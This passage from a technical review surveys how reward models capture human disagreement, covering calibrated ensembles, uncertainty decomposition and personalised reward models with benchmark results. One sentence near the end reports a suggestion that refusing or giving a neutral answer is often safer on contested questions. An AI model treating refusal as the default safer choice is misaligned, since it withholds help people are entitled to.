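A dispute over style that moves grades between 3 and 5 scores zero, even if it would split a direct vote evenly. Two answers can also divide voters when everyone gives both a 4, because the votes then depend on small preferences that the grades don't record. When the researchers labelled split pairs by hand, only 4% to 5% involved a choice between complying and refusing, and around 40% involved length. The 42% figure therefore shows what produces the most extreme predicted grades, not what people most often disagree about. Nobody collected repeated human grades for the 50 prompts, so it's unclear how many of them really divide people.

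In all the comply-or-refuse cases, WildBench's LLM judge preferred the response that complied. If reward models share that preference, they will agree on these prompts no matter how much people disagree.

### Human disagreement or the model's own uncertainty

A wide range of scores can mean that people disagree about an answer, or that a model has seen too little data to know what people think. More labels reduce the model's uncertainty, but not disagreement among people. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their method to predict only human disagreement, so its spread shouldn't shrink to zero even with unlimited data.

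An ensemble of mean-and-variance models could show both how much people's opinions vary and how much the models differ. Suppose three such models all give an answer a mean of 3 and σ = 1.5. All three predict that people's opinions vary widely. If they instead give means of 1.5, 3 and 4.5, each with σ = 0.2, each model predicts that people will agree, but the models differ on what score people will agree on. Two of these models could easily rank this answer and another in opposite orders, even if this answer doesn't divide people at all. In the first case, opposite rankings are likely only if the other answer's mean is also close to 3.

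Most work on uncertainty in reward models concerns uncertainty caused by limited data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods for estimating it, covers ensembles and Bayesian approximations, which estimate how much a score could change with different training. It classes mean-and-variance models separately, as models of noise in the labels. Its experiments suggest that the base model's size and prior training affect the quality of the estimates more than other design choices do.

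Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, divides the variance of a new rating into three parts:

variance of a new rating = one person's inconsistency + lasting differences between people + uncertainty about the average rating

Only the last part shrinks as labels accumulate. To test whether the estimates could be separated, Lail gave GPT-5.6 Terra written descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and had it predict the rolls. The rolls stood in for annotators' labels, and the true odds were known. As Lail revealed up to ten rolls of each die, the estimate of the judge's ignorance fell from 0.190 to 0.052. The estimate of real variation stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, close to the true value of 0.892. The judge's stated confidence was useless as a guide, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information.

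The benefit was less clear with human data. Lail used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, and asked which pairs should go to experts for more labels. Choosing the pairs on which the judge seemed to lack the most information removed 83% more error than choosing those with the highest total uncertainty, which wastes labels on pairs that people will always dispute. But simply choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well.

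Even a good estimate of human disagreement doesn't show what causes it. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers with repeated judgments can estimate whether variation comes from an ambiguous item, an annotator's stable tendencies, differences between groups or a change of context. With one rating per person, a vague request and a contested moral question can produce the same spread, and nothing in those ratings would train a reward model to treat them differently.

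Predicted spread can also come from a model's inability to judge answers, which neither more labels nor more annotators would fix. If a model can't tell a correct solution from a flawed one, answers that look alike to it can have both high and low grades in its training data, so it predicts both. Discarding the 30% of decisions on which the diffusion model's score distributions overlapped most raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 50.8% to 57.0%, the largest gain among five tasks with checkable answers. Whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on people's values, so the overlap there must partly reflect the model's inability to judge. On a contested question, the same overlap might reflect a real division among people, and the scores alone wouldn't show which it was.

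## Ensembles trained to disagree as people do

A model that predicts a spread of scores can show a developer that people will disagree about an answer, but the developer still has only one model to train a chatbot on. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Daniel Halpern and three colleagues, instead represents the disagreement with several reward models, each of which ranks answers differently. The developer trains a separate chatbot on each reward model. A service could then show users several chatbots' answers, let them choose a chatbot, or pick one at random for each request.

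### Matching the human vote

The members of such an ensemble have weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the members that score A above B equals the share of annotators who prefer A. The calibration error is the average squared difference:

error = average of (weight of members preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

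Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A single reward model puts all its weight on one answer, so its squared error is at least (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If three of five equally weighted models choose A and two choose B, the ensemble matches the 60% split and has no error.

This definition ignores margins. A Bradley–Terry model with a margin of 0.41 correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer A, but the definition counts it as a full vote for A. Halpern and colleagues defend this by pointing to how chatbot training uses the margin. In the standard theory, reinforcement learning divides the margin by β, a number that sets how closely the chatbot must stick to its original behaviour. If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, a β of 0.1 turns that margin into a 98% chance of writing A rather than B. The reward model correctly represents the 40% who prefer B, but the chatbot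 almost never gives them B.

In a calibrated ensemble, two members drawn at random according to their weights rank a pair in opposite orders as often as two randomly chosen people disagree about it. This happens 48% of the time for a 60/40 split and never for a unanimous pair. The ensemble is designed to match human disagreement in this way, whereas ordinary reward models can share leanings that prevent the match.

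### What the theorems guarantee

Vote shares constrain one another. Any ranking of A, B and C satisfies either one or two of the statements "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A", so the three shares must add up to between 100% and 200%. No ensemble could match three shares of 70%, which add up to 210%. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt with exact vote shares, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. A perfect ensemble exists if the votes come from people with consistent rankings. For m answers, it needs at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, which is 4,951 for 100 answers.

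Approximate calibration needs far fewer members. In a random sample of k annotators, the share who prefer A varies around the true share p with a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is never more than 1/(4k). If each annotator has a reward function that reproduces all their choices, some ensemble of 25 of these functions must therefore have an average squared error of 0.01 or less, however many people and prompts there are. A developer can't build the ensemble this way, though, because nobody has the annotators' complete reward functions.

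A calibrated ensemble could still include a member with extreme preferences. Another theorem limits the weight of such outliers and shows that a developer can remove them without collecting more votes. The theorem defines outliers by how often they disagree with a randomly chosen person, relative to the lowest rate that any reward function could achieve. Suppose the lowest rate is 5% and the ensemble's error is 0.0001. Then members that disagree with people more than 67% of the time have at most a tenth of the weight, and removing them raises the error to at most about 0.012.

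The guarantee is much weaker when people are more divided. In MultiPref, 63% of annotators on average choose the more popular answer, so every reward function disagrees with people at least 37% of the time. If the ensemble's error is 0.01, the lowest outlier threshold the theorem allows is a disagreement rate of 104%, which no member can reach.

### Training each model on the remaining error

Halpern and colleagues build their ensembles one model at a time, starting each member from the same fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters:

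1. Train the first reward model on the share of annotators who preferred each answer, not just on the majority's choice.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current share for A from the human share.
3. Train a new reward model to fit this remainder.
4. Add it to the ensemble, and recalculate all the weights to minimise the error on the training pairs.
5. Repeat from step 2. The experiments stop at eight models.

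The remainder can be negative, but the new model's prediction, σ(margin), always lies between 0 and 1. If the two answers are equally likely to be listed first, the best-fitting prediction is the remainder plus one half, limited to that range. The table shows the results for four pairs.

| People preferring A | Ensemble's share for A | Remainder | Best-fitting prediction for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
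| 60% | 100% | −0.4 | 10% |
| 90% | 100% | −0.1 | 40% |
| 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |

Where the ensemble favours A too strongly, the new model learns to favour B. Where the ensemble is already right, training does not push the new model towards either answer, even if everyone prefers A, and only the recalculated weights limit the harm from its vote. Each new member therefore corrects the earlier ones. It ranks answers consistently, but training does not make its preferences resemble those of any one person.

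### Comparison with the best single model

The researchers trained ensembles on each of four datasets. They compared each ensemble's error on new prompts with the lowest error any single reward model could achieve, which comes from matching the majority preference on every pair. Ensembles of two to four members had lower error than this on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six members.

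The bound is demanding, because no real model knows the majority's choice on every new pair. But an ensemble can sometimes beat it by hedging, without learning anything. Two equally weighted reward models that contradict each other on every pair always give A a 50% share. If a share p of annotators chose the more popular answer, this ensemble's error is (p − 0.5)², compared with (1 − p)² for the best single model. Averaged over a dataset, the best single model's error is larger by 0.75 minus the average majority share, so the ensemble beats every single model if that share is below 75%.

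| Dataset | Who voted | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Advantage of the contradictory pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | People | 4 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | Reward models | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | People | 7.6 | 84% | −0.09 |

Beating the bound on MultiPref is thus weak evidence that an ensemble has learned which pairs divide people. The Reddit result is more convincing, since hedging on every pair would fail there, but that dataset has only 3,217 pairs and covers only summaries. A harder test would compare the ensembles with a single Bradley–Terry model's predicted probabilities.

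The PersonalLLM figure also gives a rough measure of how often existing reward models disagree. If an average of 76% of ten models favour the same answer, two of them must prefer different answers on about 27% to 40% of pairs on average. This is similar to the rates of 31% and 40% in *Reward Shaping*. The PersonalLLM rate may be higher than usual because the ten models were trained or tuned for different objectives.

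Halpern and colleagues used Kendall's tau to check whether the members of their ensembles rank answers differently. For three of the ensembles, the prompts came from PRISM, a collection of conversations, many about values and controversial subjects. They describe the members as "loosely correlated". Tau was highest for the Reddit ensemble, which ranked summaries instead. A low tau shows that members rank answers differently, but not that the differences match those between people. The contradictory pair would have a tau of −1. A comparison with ordinary ensembles, whose members differ only by seed, would show how much of the variety comes from the new training method.

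### What a member represents

Suppose half of the annotators prefer an essay for assisted dying to one against it, and half prefer bullet points to plain prose on some other request. The votes are anonymous, so the annotators who prefer the essay for assisted dying could all prefer bullet points, all prefer prose, or be evenly split. An ensemble of two reward models, one favouring assisted dying and bullet points and the other favouring the opposite answers, matches the vote shares in all three cases. But each model's combination of preferences might match that of half the annotators or none of them.

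More elaborate votes don't necessarily help tell populations apart. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example in which two different populations ranking four items produce the same vote shares, even when they vote on three items at a time. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and look for any ensemble that reproduces the vote shares, not for the annotators' true groups. They also note that matching votes on pairs doesn't ensure that the right share of ensemble members would choose each answer as the best of ten.

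A split vote may not reflect lasting differences between people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that with a 60/40 vote, the variance between people's long-run averages could be anything from 0 to 0.96, and up to 80% of annotators could have had no preference and picked at random because they had to choose. If every annotator would choose A six times out of ten, the ensemble of five models misrepresents their shared indecision as two groups with fixed preferences.

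Besides asking the same people twice, a developer can let them abstain, which shows how many have no preference. In a simulation, the right response to a disagreement was to treat it as noise, personalise the answer, or ask for more information, depending on the case. A rule that chose between these responses using only anonymous votes was close to guessing, even with 512 votes per question. The rule became reliable when people both voted repeatedly and could abstain.

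The published examples suggest that the members of Halpern and colleagues' ensembles differ mostly in style and emphasis. For three chosen prompts, the paper prints the answer that each of five members ranked highest. On whether the Bible is based on facts, all five answers are cautious, but they vary in length and in how much they emphasize history or spiritual guidance. On which sport is the most difficult, two members chose the same answer. The answers to "How long does capitalism have to fail?" come closest to showing a difference in values. One member's top answer emphasizes capitalism's adaptability and innovation, while another's lists market bubbles, monopolies and poor regulation, but neither endorses or condemns capitalism outright.

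These examples can't rule out moral differences. All the candidate answers to a prompt came from one language model, so if it wrote only cautious answers, a member with a strong moral lean had no partisan answer to choose. But the training data also make style the more likely difference, because most of the causes of split votes identified in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were stylistic. When members rank answers about religion or capitalism, they are probably extrapolating from votes on other subjects. That is risky. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tuned a language model to match opinion shares and found that its performance on a new topic depended on how closely that topic was related to the ones used in tuning.

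Nobody seems to have sorted ensemble members' disagreements over which answer is better by whether they concern values, the meaning of the request, or style. Testing the members on pairs of answers that differ in only one of these respects would show what each member had learned, but not whether any group of people shares its preferences.

### Keeping track of who voted

Annotator identities make it possible to see whether supporters of assisted dying are also the people who like bullet points. A developer can sort annotators by demographic traits or by how they vote, then train a reward model for each group. A personalised reward model goes further and predicts the preferences of one person. Because nobody labels enough answers to train a large model from scratch, these methods share most of the model between people. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method called LoRe, which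 learns K reward functions for everyone and K weights for each person:

reward for person n = w₁V₁(x, y) + w₂V₂(x, y) + … + w_K V_K(x, y)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If V₁ favours detail and V₂ favours brevity, someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 mostly wants detail. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* treats the resulting personal models as potential members of a jury that judges a chatbot's behaviour.

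*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what anonymous votes can hide. Three groups of equal size value summaries of different lengths as follows.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

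Ordinary training on the pooled votes ranks medium-length summaries first, because they win 50.3% of comparisons with each alternative. But they have the lowest average value, and no group strongly favours them. Separate reward models would preserve the strong preferences for short and long summaries.

Even a little information about annotators helps. Shirali and colleagues prove that knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough to estimate how much people's margins vary. Practical training methods can't do this reliably from anonymous votes. They also trained reward models for three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. An ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the order of the users' average reward. Using labels on which all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. Because these users differed only over length, the gain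 may not carry over to moral questions.

Knowing who gave each rating can also reveal that an apparent disagreement isn't real. One annotator may grade two answers 2 and 3 while another grades them 4 and 5, although both prefer the same answer by the same amount. *PEBS* (2026) uses stable annotator identifiers to correct for these differences in how people use the scale. It estimates a separate correction for each annotator, but pulls the estimates towards what is typical of the group so that a few unusual ratings don't count too much.

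Dividing people into groups faces serious objections. Halpern and colleagues point out that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that preferences change with context. Narrow groups may also have too few votes to train on. Fully personal models avoid fixed groups, but they take more resources to train and store, and they could create echo chambers by giving people only what they already favour. A small calibrated ensemble reduces these problems, but we don't know whom each member represents. On highly contested questions, Halpern and colleagues suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the public's split.

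Even one person's votes may not fit a single reward function. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models people who judge an automated decision rule by several priorities and can't always choose decisively between two outcomes. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may vote inconsistently when the two conflict. A personalised reward model would have to treat that conflict as noise or as a fixed trade-off between the two values.

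### How well personalised reward models do

Recent benchmarks are discouraging, but they test only part of what these models are meant to do. *Personalized RewardBench* takes questions from real users, each with a list of what that user wanted covered, and pairs each question with two answers, one written to address the list and one written to avoid it. The table shows how often some of the models preferred the answer that addresses the list. VPL infers a hidden description of each user from their choices, and PAL represents users as mixtures of a few typical ones.

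| Reward model | Arts and entertainment | Lifestyle | Society and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 67% | 67% | 72% |
| InternLM2-7B | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Bradley–Terry, trained on the task | 59% | 58% | 61% |
| VPL | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| PAL | 49% | 49% | 51% |

The two general models had no information about the users but mostly did better than the personalised ones. But the benchmark has only one question per user, so the researchers had to adapt methods that normally learn from several choices by the same person. The answers also differ in more than personal fit. Human raters gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others 4.3 to 4.6, a difference that a general reward model could detect. The best result, 76%, came from Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers.

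*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models can follow a preference that the prompt makes clear. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, length, technical level, objectivity and structure, then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models and LLM judges picked the right answer out of four only 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

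Rewording a prompt also changed many rankings. A Skywork-V2 model ranked all four answers the same way across three phrasings in only 58% of cases. The winner, which was slightly more accurate, did so in 16%. Describing a user's tastes in the prompt is therefore an unreliable way to personalise a reward model, because the same model could reverse its rankings when the same user is described differently. Zhou and Li vary only style, so their results don't show whether reward models can represent a user's moral views.

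Better accuracy might not produce better chatbots either. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) studies reward models that guide a chatbot while it writes, so that developers don't have to train a new one for every user. The reward models' accuracy was only weakly related to how well the guided chatbots could tell which responses a user preferred, with a Kendall's tau of 0.08 to 0.31. A developer who chose the most accurate personalised reward model could easily end up with a chatbot that suits its user less well than another would.
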